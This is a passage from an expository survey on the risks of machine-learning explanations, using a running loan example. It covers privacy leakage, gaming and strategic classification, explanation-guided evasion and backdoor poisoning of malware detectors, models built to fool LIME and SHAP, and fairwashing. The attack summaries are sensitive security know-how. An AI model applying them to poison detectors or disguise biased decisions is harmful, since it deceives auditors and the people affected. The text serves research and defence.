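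The guarantee extends to anything that someone later computes from the model without going back to the data. This post-processing property follows from the definition, because the models that a calculation would turn into a revealing explanation form a set S, and the inequality already covers that set. A gradient from a privately trained model, or a counterfactual that a program finds by searching the model, is therefore as safe for past customers as the model itself.

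The argument doesn't cover an explainer that uses the data. The lender's SHAP program looks up averages in a file of past customers, and a program that returns real customers as examples exposes the data more directly. In the *DeepLeak* tests, private training cut the attack on LIME from 10.3% to zero on CIFAR-10. ProtoDash explains a prediction by showing representative examples from a dataset, and private training only cut the attack on it from 14.9% to 13.8%.

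Ezzeddine and colleagues also used a generator that draws on the training records, so their counterfactuals had no such protection. They report that with an ε of 3, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%, and conclude that counterfactuals can undo much of the benefit of private training. However, 27% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than random guessing. An attacker who reversed every answer would have been right 73% of the time without counterfactuals, so the real gain may be much smaller.

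### Why it does not protect the applicant

Differential privacy in training protects the records in D, which don't include the applicant's. Suppose the lender trains its model this way and the noise changes the weight on income from 2 to 2.1. Her attribution for income becomes 2.1 × (3 − 4) = −2.1. The thief finds the new weight by submitting his own applications to the same model, divides by it, and again arrives at €30,000. The noise doesn't stop him because he only needs the formula that produced her letter, even if that formula is less accurate.

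*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested defences for people in the applicant's position. The researchers ran Duddu and Boutet's attack against models trained on synthetic records, models trained with differential privacy, and explanations with added noise. In the best case, one defence reduced the attack's success by 49% while preserving the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

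The study's privately trained models had learned very little. On census data, accuracy fell from 85% to about 76%, which is what a model would get by giving everyone the most common answer. On hospital data, where patients were split evenly between two classes, accuracy fell from 57% to about 50%. A model that gives everyone the same answer has little to explain, so a weaker attack on it would not show that private training protects applicants.

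The lender could instead apply differential privacy to the applicant's own record by adding noise to the explanation. Any two applicants would then have to be almost equally likely to receive any given explanation. For incomes from zero to €100,000, the attribution for income runs from −8 to +12. The standard method with an ε of 1 would add random noise averaging 20 points in size. Her true figure is −2, so the letter would be worthless to her. She already knows her own income, so the danger comes from other people reading the letter. The lender can protect her much more easily by controlling who sees it and leaving out numbers she doesn't need.

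Noise designed against a particular attack can be much milder. Allana and colleagues describe work by Jeong and colleagues on face recognition, in which one network learned to add tiny changes to explanations while another tried to rebuild the faces from them. The changes reduced how much the explanations revealed, and the recognition model did not need retraining. This protection is not guaranteed to work against an attacker who uses a different method.

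### Making the explanations private

An explainer that needs personal data can protect that data by adding its own noise. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) shows how to do this for explanations like LIME's. The explainer fits the linear model to a dataset of real records in many small steps and adds random noise at each step.

Each new explanation uses part of a fixed privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 100 explanations with an ε of 0.01 each bring the total to 1. More careful accounting allows more explanations within the same budget. Patel and colleagues save budget by reusing earlier explanations. If a new case is very close to one the program has already explained, it returns the same explanation and uses no more of the budget. Otherwise, it starts from the most suitable earlier explanation and needs fewer steps.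 In their tests, the first hundred or so requests accounted for most of the budget used. Once the budget runs out, the program can still answer from its past explanations alone, though less accurately.

Private explanations can be good when there is plenty of data. For film reviews, with an ε of 0.1 per explanation, they shared on average 3.9 of their five most influential words with LIME's. But the program had nearly nine million reviews, and the error bound grows as the dataset shrinks or the number of features rises. A lender with 5,000 past customers would have to accept much rougher explanations or a weaker privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers the dataset behind the explanations and, more weakly, the training data, but not the person who asks for an explanation.

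### Clipping, masking and noise

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried cheaper measures that come with no guarantee. Five of their 15 methods have no settings to adjust, so they altered the output in three steps:

- clipping, which pulls extreme attributions back to a limit
- masking, which sets weak attributions to zero
- adding random noise

For the other ten methods, they searched for settings that revealed less. Coarser explanations generally revealed less. SHAP was safer when it divided an image into fewer, larger pieces, and a method that hides one patch of the image at a time was safer with larger patches.

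The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training images that the attack correctly identified as training images, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The differentially private training used an ε of 8 and reduced the model's accuracy by about 10%.

| Method | No defence | Altered output or settings | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
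| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that these measures, which require no retraining, reduced leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while explanation utility fell by an average of at most 3.3%. But the researchers chose the settings by testing them against their own attack, and a different attack might recover some of the hidden information.

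The 3.3% is also easy to misread because the study uses "utility" to mean stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for everybody would score perfectly. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise alone improved the stability of one type of heat map by 88%, although random noise can't have made the heat map more accurate. The study doesn't show whether the altered explanations still describe what the model does.

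At the lender, clipping attributions to 1.5 points would turn −2, −1.5 and −1 into −1.5, −1.5 and −1, so the applicant could no longer see that income hurt her most. Noise with a typical size of 0.4 points would make the thief's estimate of her income wrong by only about €2,000.

### Changing the model instead

A defence that protects a model's predictions may not protect its explanations. MemGuard adds carefully chosen noise to a model's confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, but Sharma and colleagues found that it made little difference against the attack by Liu and colleagues. On traffic signs, using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path to the input, the attack found 36% of the training images without MemGuard and 33% with it. MemGuard leaves the model itself unchanged, so the model still reacts differently to training images when someone hides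 their important pixels.

Their own defence, TIER, published in July 2026, changes how the model is trained. It hides the 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels with the largest gradients, and penalises the model if its predictions shift a lot or if its confidence falls by very different amounts for different images. The attack's average accuracy fell from 62–87% to 52–60%, and on traffic signs it found at most 0.15% of the training images. The models' own accuracy fell from 48% to 42% on CIFAR-100 and from 75% to 74% on traffic signs. Private training with an ε of 100 reduced it to 14% and 26%, respectively.

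TIER did not entirely remove the difference between training images and others. With 10% of the pixels hidden, predictions on CIFAR-100 now moved less for training images (0.12) than for others (0.18), the reverse of the original pattern. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for this reversed pattern. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by training an attack, which could learn the pattern in either direction, on the defended model itself. The attack was right 58% of the time on CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.69, which is much weaker than before but still better than guessing.

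The explanations also became less faithful. A faithful heat map marks pixels that affect the output, so hiding the marked pixels should change the output more than hiding others. Before the defence, the correlation between how strongly pixels were marked and how much hiding them changed the output was already weak, at 0.11 or less. Afterwards it lay between −0.07 and 0.04, which is effectively none. Another measure, which checks whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, hardly changed. For most methods, the heat maps also still closely resembled the old ones on one measure of similarity. A doctor would see such a map highlight a plausible part of the scan and could not tell that those pixels had little to do with the result.

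## Attackers who want a different decision

Many people who study a refusal letter want the loan, not the lender's formula or anyone's personal data. The letter can do harm by helping them, depending on how they try to get the loan.

### Improvement, gaming and evasion

Our applicant scores 4 and needs 5. If she finds a better job and earns €35,000, she reaches 5 and is probably more likely to repay as well. This is improvement, and the lender should welcome it. She also reaches 5 if she claims to have lived at her address for four years when she has lived there for two, but she is no more likely to repay than before. This is gaming, because she has changed an input without changing what the lender uses it to measure.

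People can game a decision without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy books they never read. The paper uses "gaming" only for moves like this, which break no rules. A lender loses the same money whether an applicant games the decision or makes a false statement, so it has to plan for both.

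Evasion means getting past a detector meant to catch you, as malware authors try to do. They can't pass honestly, because a harmless program is useless to them. A lender can hope that some readers will act on its explanations, but companies that sell malware detectors never want malware authors to act on theirs.

### Which features an applicant can fake

The risk of gaming depends on how cheaply someone can change or misreport the features that an explanation mentions.

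| Feature | Who vouches for it | Honest way to reach 5 | Dishonest way | What the lender can tell her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | The credit agency | Correct a wrong entry, or wait for an old one to lapse | Difficult | That a clean record would be enough |
| Income | Nobody, unless the lender checks payslips | Earn €35,000 | Type a higher figure | The €35,000, if it checks payslips |
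| Years at address | Nobody | Stay two more years | Type "4" | That a short residence counted against her |

A reasonable rule is to explain verified features fully and to leave out exact thresholds for the others. But leaving out the threshold of 4 years at one address protects the lender less than it seems to, because an applicant who is willing to lie and knows that longer is better can enter "20". The exact figure helps him only if large lies are riskier than small ones, for instance because staff would query a 25-year-old who claims 20 years at one address.

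It works better to verify the feature. If the lender asks for a tenancy agreement, it can tell honest applicants that four years would be enough. The lender also has the applicant's first form, so it can spot the lie if she reapplies two weeks later and claims two extra years. It could not use that form to catch a friend who has read her letter and tells the same lie in a first application.

Tools that let people adjust an explanation need particular care. Sokol and Flach let users choose which features a counterfactual may mention, and warn that someone could use this freedom to game the model. At the lender, an applicant could ask to see only changes to years at address, and would learn the one figure they could easily fake. The lender could avoid this by offering the choice only for features it checks.

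### A game between the lender and its applicants

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Contestant has a true record x, sees the rule, and may present a different record Δ(x) at a cost c. The correct decision for the true record is h(x). The payoffs are:

- Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)
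- Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Turning a refusal into an approval is worth 2 to Contestant, so he changes his record only if that costs less than 2.

Suppose applicants with a true score of 5 or more are good risks, and applicants will make the effort to gain up to one point but no more. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 5, everyone with a true score of at least 4 gets a loan, including the bad risks between 4 and 5. If it publishes a pass mark of 6 instead, the bad risks would need to gain more than one point, so they don't try, while good risks between 5 and 6 can still raise their scores enough to pass. Every decision is then correct, even though the rule is public.

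This burdens creditworthy applicants. Braverman and Garg make the same point in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), where fully qualified people have to make an extra effort only because others might game the rule. The result is worse if lying is the easiest way to gain a point, because an honest applicant with a true score of 5.5 no longer gets a loan. The model assumes that everyone manipulates their record when they would benefit, and a lender that relies on this assumption penalises those who don't.

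The lender also has to know how much each change costs an applicant. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are simple, as when going from owning 50 books to owning 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large case.

### Choosing which advice to give

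A lender could give out only counterfactuals instead of publishing its rule, and choose them with people's reactions in mind. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) work out how to choose them in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*. Their lender shows each refused applicant one counterfactual from a list of at most k. Applicants follow the advice if they would gain more than they lose by doing so. Without the limit k, someone could pose as many different applicants and reconstruct the whole policy.

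The lender picks the advice that an applicant would follow and that makes repayment most likely, which may not be the easiest option for her. If our applicant would be willing to work towards either €35,000 or €40,000, the lender would mention €40,000. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the larger improvement is likely to serve her better in the long run. That may be true, but she would wait longer than necessary for her loan without knowing it.

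Finding the best list is NP-hard. However, adding a counterfactual never lowers the lender's profit, and each addition helps less as the list grows, since some of the people it suits already have good advice. The lender can therefore build the list greedily, as Faithful Defense does with its conditions, with the same guarantee of at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result. If the lender also adjusts its approval rule, adding a counterfactual can lower its profit, because it has to approve people who already match that counterfactual and whom it might have pushed to improve further. A randomised version of the method then guarantees only about 37% (1/e) of the best possible result.

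Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez simulated how people would respond, using data from the loan platform LendingClub and from a bank's credit card customers. Lenders earned more with either method than with no explanations, the explanations easiest to act on, or a diverse set. Among the card customers, better explanations improved few people's prospects until the approval rule changed too, partly because nobody can erase a history of overdue payments. The greedy method also left out people over 60, a small group in the data, until the researchers reserved part of the list of explanations for each age group.

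The calculations assume that someone who changes their values will repay as reliably as people who already had the new ones. This is plausible for a higher income, but not for a false "4" in the address box. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez concede that the assumption is likely to fail in practice, so a lender would be wise to apply the method only to features that it checks and that really affect repayment.

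Counterfactuals do have an advantage over other partial explanations. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) points out that people who act on partial information may end up no better off. An applicant who learns only that her income counted for −2 might raise it to €32,000 and gain nothing. The paper shows that counterfactuals don't mislead people in this way, and that recommending actions is enough to produce any response that doesn't harm the recipient.

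### What secrecy costs the lender

Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the rule secret an unreliable defence against gaming, because information about it leaks and outsiders can learn from the decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers collected data from the public to work out the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA.

Secrecy that only half works can make a lender's decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

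err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the real rule, f̂ is what applicants believe it to be, and err is the share of wrong decisions.

Suppose the lender uses the pass mark of 6 but keeps it secret, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 5.8. Someone with a true score of 5.1 raises it to 5.8 and doesn't get the loan. Someone with 5.9 does nothing and doesn't get it either. The lender now turns down everyone with a true score between 5 and 6, all of them good risks, so a 0.2-point error in the guess leads to wrong decisions across a full point of scores. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the pass mark is 6.2, only those between 5 and 5.2 give up, and the others get their loans after more effort than they needed.

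Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive whenever the share of people in the affected band is more than twice the error rate the rule would have if everyone knew it. They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, where applicants had to learn the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy cost about 9 percentage points of accuracy. With 4,096 results each, far more than any real applicant would see, it still cost about 4. (The "correct" answers were Prosper's own risk ratings, not actual repayments.)

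In the simulation, one user of Prosper's social network would have got a loan with her true details, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was turned down. Users with few contacts generally did worse because they had less to learn from.

These results count against designing a lending rule for people who know it and then hiding it, but not against all secrecy. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about a hidden rule could allow for them, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which secrecy improved accuracy.

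Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a lender that keeps updating its rule while applicants know only the earlier versions. An applicant who could see the current rule would leave her record alone when no change would help, but one who has to guess may alter it anyway, so the lender learns from distorted records. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the lender's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ) in some situations and by k in others. The value of γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the longer applicants remember old rules, while k is the largest number of different true records that applicants could disguise as the same one. With a γ of 0.9, the first factor is 10. The increase for an ordinary lender would probably be much smaller, because the proof assumes the least favourable sequence of applicants.

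### Telling applicants part of the rule

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, consider a lender that announces several possible rules, one of which is real. They assume applicants are cautious and change their records only if the change would work under every announced rule.

Suppose the real pass mark is 5 and the lender says only that it lies between 5 and 6. Bad risks can't reach 6, so they don't try. Good risks pass whether or not they do anything, although some will make an unnecessary effort. Honest applicants do better than they would under a public pass mark of 6, because someone with a true score of 5.5 who refuses to lie still gets her loan. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the pass mark has the same effect as making changes harder. It can discourage gaming, but it can't raise the best accuracy the lender could achieve in principle.

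Being vague about the weights can improve accuracy. In a test on artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% with a single public rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. On US census data about employment, with simulated behaviour, accuracy rose with the permitted amount of ambiguity and then levelled off, so an intermediate amount was best.

In the same experiment, when Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a rule for full disclosure and added the ambiguity afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance. A lender that wants vaguer letters therefore has to choose the rule and the vagueness together. The approach also depends on applicants being cautious, because someone who can lie without consequence will claim enough to pass under every rule on the list.

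### Detectors of malware, intrusion, fraud and spam

A fraudster can try far more often than a loan applicant, and he learns something from each blocked attempt. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) notes that fraudsters change their methods in response to detection, so past measurements of which features matter stop being valid.

Honest people need much less detail from a detector than from a lender. A customer whose card payment is blocked mainly needs to know that the bank blocked it and how to confirm the payment was hers. According to the same paper, the customer-service staff who talk to her need a non-technical explanation, while the fraud analysts who decide whether to override the block need evidence about individual features.

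Analysts and attackers want the same information. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) observe that the two use explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions, and that some published systems give explanations to analysts while also exposing them to attackers. In *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe a detector that flags someone as probing a network for weaknesses because they made many short connections and few successful logins. That explanation helps an analyst confirm the alarm, but it would also tell the intruder which behavior to change. An operator can show the evidence only to analysts, and some laws allow for this by exempting from disclosure details that would help spammers or people who manipulate search rankings.

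These explanations may also help analysts less than their designers hope. Nadeem and colleagues found that only 14% of the security studies they reviewed tested explanations on users, with a median of eight participants. Bhusal and colleagues found that explanation methods often identified different features as important.

As with loans, some features are safer to reveal than others. A spammer who removes the link from his message defeats its purpose, so he can't easily act on an explanation that mentions the link. Using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier that accounts for how hard each feature is to change. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates of difficulty were only roughly right.

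### What attackers gained from explanations

Several studies have used explanations to get malware past detectors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes how Aryal and colleagues used SHAP values to find the parts of a file that most influenced a detector called MalConv, then altered those parts while keeping the program working. On 6,000 malicious Windows programs, this evaded detection significantly more often than random changes did. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) used explanations mainly to understand why such attacks succeed or fail, but also used them in a case study to make an attack more effective.

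Aryal and colleagues computed the SHAP values on the detector itself, so their result shows what an attacker with a copy of the model could do. It gives little evidence about how much a vendor's customers could learn from explanations of individual files.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tests how attackers with different levels of access can poison a detector, which means tampering with the data it learns from. Security companies train their detectors partly on files that anyone can submit, so an attacker can submit harmless files that share an unusual combination of features. The detector learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then adds it to malware. SHAP values help the attacker choose the combination.

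The researchers measured what share of the malware carrying the combination a detector still caught after the attack, counting only malware it had caught before. An attacker with the model and all its training data reduced this share from 100% to under 3% by poisoning 1% of the training files. The detector worked as well as before on other files, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

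With less access, the attack became weaker:

- An attacker who had to compute the SHAP values on a different model, and again poisoned 1% of the files, left about 18% of the marked malware detected.
- An attacker who also had to limit himself to the 17 features that the researchers' tool could alter in any Windows program left about 55% detected.
- When he also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous combination, about 89% was still detected with 1% of the files poisoned, and about 60% with 4%.

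The figure of under 3% is therefore a worst case. None of these attackers needed the vendor's explanations, because they computed the SHAP values themselves. Withholding explanations would stop only attackers who could not train a reasonable substitute model. Checking the submitted files would address the threat more directly, though Severi and colleagues tried several defences and found the attack difficult to stop completely.

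### Shuffling the most important features

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRand*, propose a defence for vendors that want to keep giving explanations. It hides which features matter most to the detector overall:

1. The vendor adds up the SHAP values across its own data and ranks the features.
2. It goes through the top features and randomly swaps some of them with features from just below the top, favouring swaps that do the least damage to the explanations.
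3. When a customer submits a file, the vendor alters the SHAP values as little as possible to make them fit the new ranking.

Since the vendor makes the swaps only once, an attacker can't undo them by averaging many replies, as he could if each reply had fresh noise. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues also derive limits on the number of poisoned files and the size of the hidden combination that a protected detector can withstand.

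The swaps satisfy local differential privacy, which here means that an attacker who sees the altered ranking can't be sure what the original was. Suppose the vendor protects ten top features, has eleven possible replacements, and every swap would do equal damage. With a total ε of 1 shared among the ten, each would keep its place only about 9% of the time, so analysts would see a largely false ranking. Keeping each one in place half the time would require a total ε of about 24, which is a very weak privacy guarantee for the ranking as a whole.

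Nguyen, Lai and colleagues report that the explanations remain faithful, and swapping two features of similar importance may do little harm. But an analyst who uses the ranking to decide which alarms to investigate could still choose the wrong ones. The defence also does nothing against an attacker who trains his own model and computes SHAP values on that.

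## When the explanation itself is false or slanted

The adversaries discussed so far want to read an explanation. The lender can also be an adversary, because it writes the explanation and may prefer applicants to believe something that suits it. Our applicant is then the victim, and giving her less detail makes her easier to deceive.

### The argument against explanations made after the fact

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing, as when a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context, the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan has a reason to give an explanation the applicant can't contest, because she might otherwise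 use it to prove discrimination.

Their criticism concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate program produces for a decision the model has already made. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all work this way. The argument has four steps:

1. Many explanations that the law asks for pass between parties with opposed interests.
2. Many different post-hoc explanations fit the same decision, and nothing singles out one of them as correct.
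3. The provider can therefore choose one that suits it.
4. Such explanations therefore can't do what the law wants from them, which is to justify trust and to help people contest a decision or do better next time.

The claim about opposed interests is only partly true of a loan refusal. Lender and applicant both gain if a creditworthy applicant learns what to change and reapplies. Their interests clash when she suspects unfair treatment, and sometimes in other cases. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding blame and putting off unwanted applicants among a provider's possible motives. Bordt and colleagues add that people who explain themselves repeatedly to the same listener have a reputation to protect, while an applicant may get only one letter. But a lender sends thousands of letters, and a regulator could compare them. The argument is about incentives, and the paper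 has no evidence on how many lenders slant their reasons.

### Four ways to change the reasons

The evidence that explanations are ambiguous is much stronger. Bordt and colleagues identify four things a provider can adjust.

The choice of explanation method can slant an explanation. The gradient of the lender's formula, (2, −3, 0.5), makes missed payments look most important, while the SHAP values of −2, −1.5 and −1 rank income first. Both describe the formula correctly. In a test on US census data, SHAP gave a person's age a large role in a prediction, while a counterfactual-based method ranked capital gains first for the same prediction.

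An explanation also depends on the method's parameters, such as how a counterfactual program weighs a change in income against a change in years at the current address. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

The provider can also change the decision boundary by choosing a different model. On diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. A lender with several equally accurate models could deploy the one whose explanations it prefers.

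Finally, the provider can change the reference group whose averages SHAP uses. Here are our applicant's SHAP values against three groups:

| Reference group | Average values | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | (4, 0.5, 4) | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Approved customers with similar incomes and clean records | (3, 0, 4) | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Approved customers with one missed payment and a short residence | (4, 1, 2) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

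The model is the same in every row, and the base (8.5, 8 or 6) plus the values always equals her score of 4. When she is compared with the second group, the reasons leave out income, although another €5,000 would have got her the loan. With the third group, they leave out the missed payment, so if it belongs to somebody else she may never discover the mistake. A lender that always compared applicants with people on the same income would never have to mention income, which might appeal to a lender that expected complaints from part-time workers.

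Bordt and colleagues concede that tests can rule out some unreasonable methods, such as those that barely depend on the model, and that researchers have found sensible defaults for some settings. This narrows the choice of method, but all three rows of the table would pass such a test.

### Whether anyone would notice

A provider has less freedom to choose explanations that suit it if an auditor can detect the choice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how likely an auditor is to do so. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. In their example, the provider, Bob, prefers explanations that change few features. He tells Alice that she would have got her loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He leaves out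 that she would also have got it if she had been a man, even though that changes only one feature.

In a test on census data, researchers produced ten counterfactuals per person and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor with all the code could see that it often hadn't. If the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because so many counterfactuals tied for the fewest. In eight of the first 100 cases, the auditor could see that the provider had broken its stated rule. An auditor therefore needs a large sample and a criterion that produces few ties.

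Even then, the provider can look at the candidate explanations first and then announce whichever criterion favours the one it wants. Randomness in the explanation program also makes slanted explanations harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the slanted explanations looked better than the honest ones.

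These results come from a program that stops at the first counterfactual it finds. A program that always found the nearest one would depend less on chance, but the lender would still decide what "nearest" means.

### How far the conclusion follows

Bordt and colleagues' conclusion is most convincing when an applicant wants to prove discrimination, because the provider can leave out exactly the explanation she needs. It seems too strong when the explanation is meant as advice, because she can test a counterfactual. If our applicant earns €35,000 and the lender keeps its model, she will get the loan, whatever the lender's reason for choosing that figure. In Hinns and colleagues' example, Alice does get her loan two years later, but she has lost those years and the evidence that her gender mattered.

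Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination across many applicants, but it doesn't help one applicant with a mistake in her record, because she can't carry out an audit and needs a reason for her own case.

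### Models built to fool the explainer

Some providers might give false explanations rather than choose among true ones. LIME and SHAP explain a model by querying it with made-up inputs. For example, SHAP might query the lender's model about an applicant with an income of €30,000 and half a missed payment. A dishonest lender could program its system to detect such queries and answer them with a harmless formula.

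In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that each contained a biased rule that decided purely by race or gender, a harmless rule, and a classifier trained to tell real records from altered ones. The models applied the biased rule to records the classifier judged to be real and the harmless rule to the rest.

They tested the models on data about reoffending, crime rates and German credit. On the two crime datasets, LIME ranked a harmless feature first in every test case, although race alone determined the decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, but the disguise still removed the sensitive feature from first place in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the data and the harmless rule. It also changed some real decisions, so the disguised models agreed with the original biased rules on only 75% to 91% of real records.

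A disguise designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so an examiner could expose it by trying a second method. These models also decided by race or gender alone, so anyone who counted the decisions for each group would have noticed the bias immediately, though a milder bias would be harder to detect this way.

### Fairwashing

A lender can also leave its model alone and publish a flattering description of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name, defining it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that imitate a model and gives each list a penalty:

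penalty = (1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference in how often two groups get the favourable prediction. A higher β favours lists that look fairer, and a higher λ favours shorter ones. The program produces many lists, and the company picks the one it wants to show.

A model that predicted incomes from census data had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best surrogate showed a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. On data about reoffending, the surrogate cut the apparent racial gap from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, so it misdescribed about one decision in four. LaundryML was more effective at justifying single decisions. For every refused woman tested in the census data, it found rules that matched the model's decision and showed no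 gap among similar people.

The surrogates were slightly less accurate for people outside the group the company had prepared them for, but checking for such a drop may not catch fairwashing. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that fairwashed surrogates worked about as well for new people, and even for other models. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 81% of cases in the hardest of four datasets and more than 96% in the easiest, so high fidelity is weak evidence of honesty. The paper suggests measuring how much unfairness varies among all the surrogates with high fidelity, because a wide range means the company had plenty of room to choose one that looks fair.

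A surrogate can mislead without anyone intending it. The lender's two income limits leave out years at address, so readers would not learn that the lender marks down people who have recently moved.

### Outsiders who forge explanations

An honest lender can still send out a forged explanation if someone else has tampered with its system. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, sort these attacks by what the attacker can alter:

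- **The input.** Tiny changes to an image can move the highlighted region of a heat map while the prediction stays the same.
- **The model.** Someone who trains or supplies a model can plant a hidden trigger. When the trigger appears in an input, the heat map highlights the wrong regions.
- **The whole system.** An attacker who controls everything can take the prediction from one model and the explanation from another. Fairwashing belongs here, so the attacker may be the owner.

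Attackers also differ in what they want to change. A company that hides bias keeps its decisions and changes the explanations. A fraudster needs to change the detector's decision so that his payment passes, while the explanation still looks normal to analysts.

Many papers promise "robust" explanations, but Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same term for different guarantees. For some, "attributional robustness" means that an explanation can change only in proportion to the input:

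distance between explanations ≤ K × distance between inputs

Others define robustness as explanations differing by no more than a fixed amount when two inputs are close together and get the same decision. This second guarantee no longer holds once an attack changes the decision. Both kinds of robustness also help the fraudster, who wants the explanation to stay the same when the decision changes. A defender therefore has to know which attacker to expect before asking for robustness.

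Neither guarantee restrains the lender. Its SHAP values satisfy the formula above with K = 3, since no weight is larger than 3, but the lender could still remove income from the letter by changing the reference group. Both definitions compare two inputs to the same system, so they don't cover an owner who changes the system.

Noppel and Wressnegger found few defences designed for attacks on explanations. One useful defence combines several explanation methods, because an attack on one often fails against others.

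### Fixing the method in advance

The lender could protect itself against the earlier adversaries by disclosing less. Protecting applicants from the lender requires more disclosure, though not all of it has to go to applicants.

The easiest measure is for the lender to publish its explanation method, settings, reference group and tie-breaking rule before it makes any decisions. Hinns and colleagues favour constraints like these over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The lender would then have to compare every applicant with the same (4, 0.5, 4) and could not leave income out of our applicant's letter.

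Publishing the averages would help the letter thief, who needs them to turn SHAP values back into an income and a payment record. The lender could give the reference group only to an auditor, but then applicants would have to trust the auditor to check it.

A fixed method also doesn't stop the lender from choosing a model whose explanations it likes. It may even help a lender that wants to cheat with the technique Slack and colleagues demonstrated, because the lender knows which method to fool. An auditor should therefore test the model with both the published method and an unannounced one.

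### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who sees only explanations can't rule out fairwashing. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 usually reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

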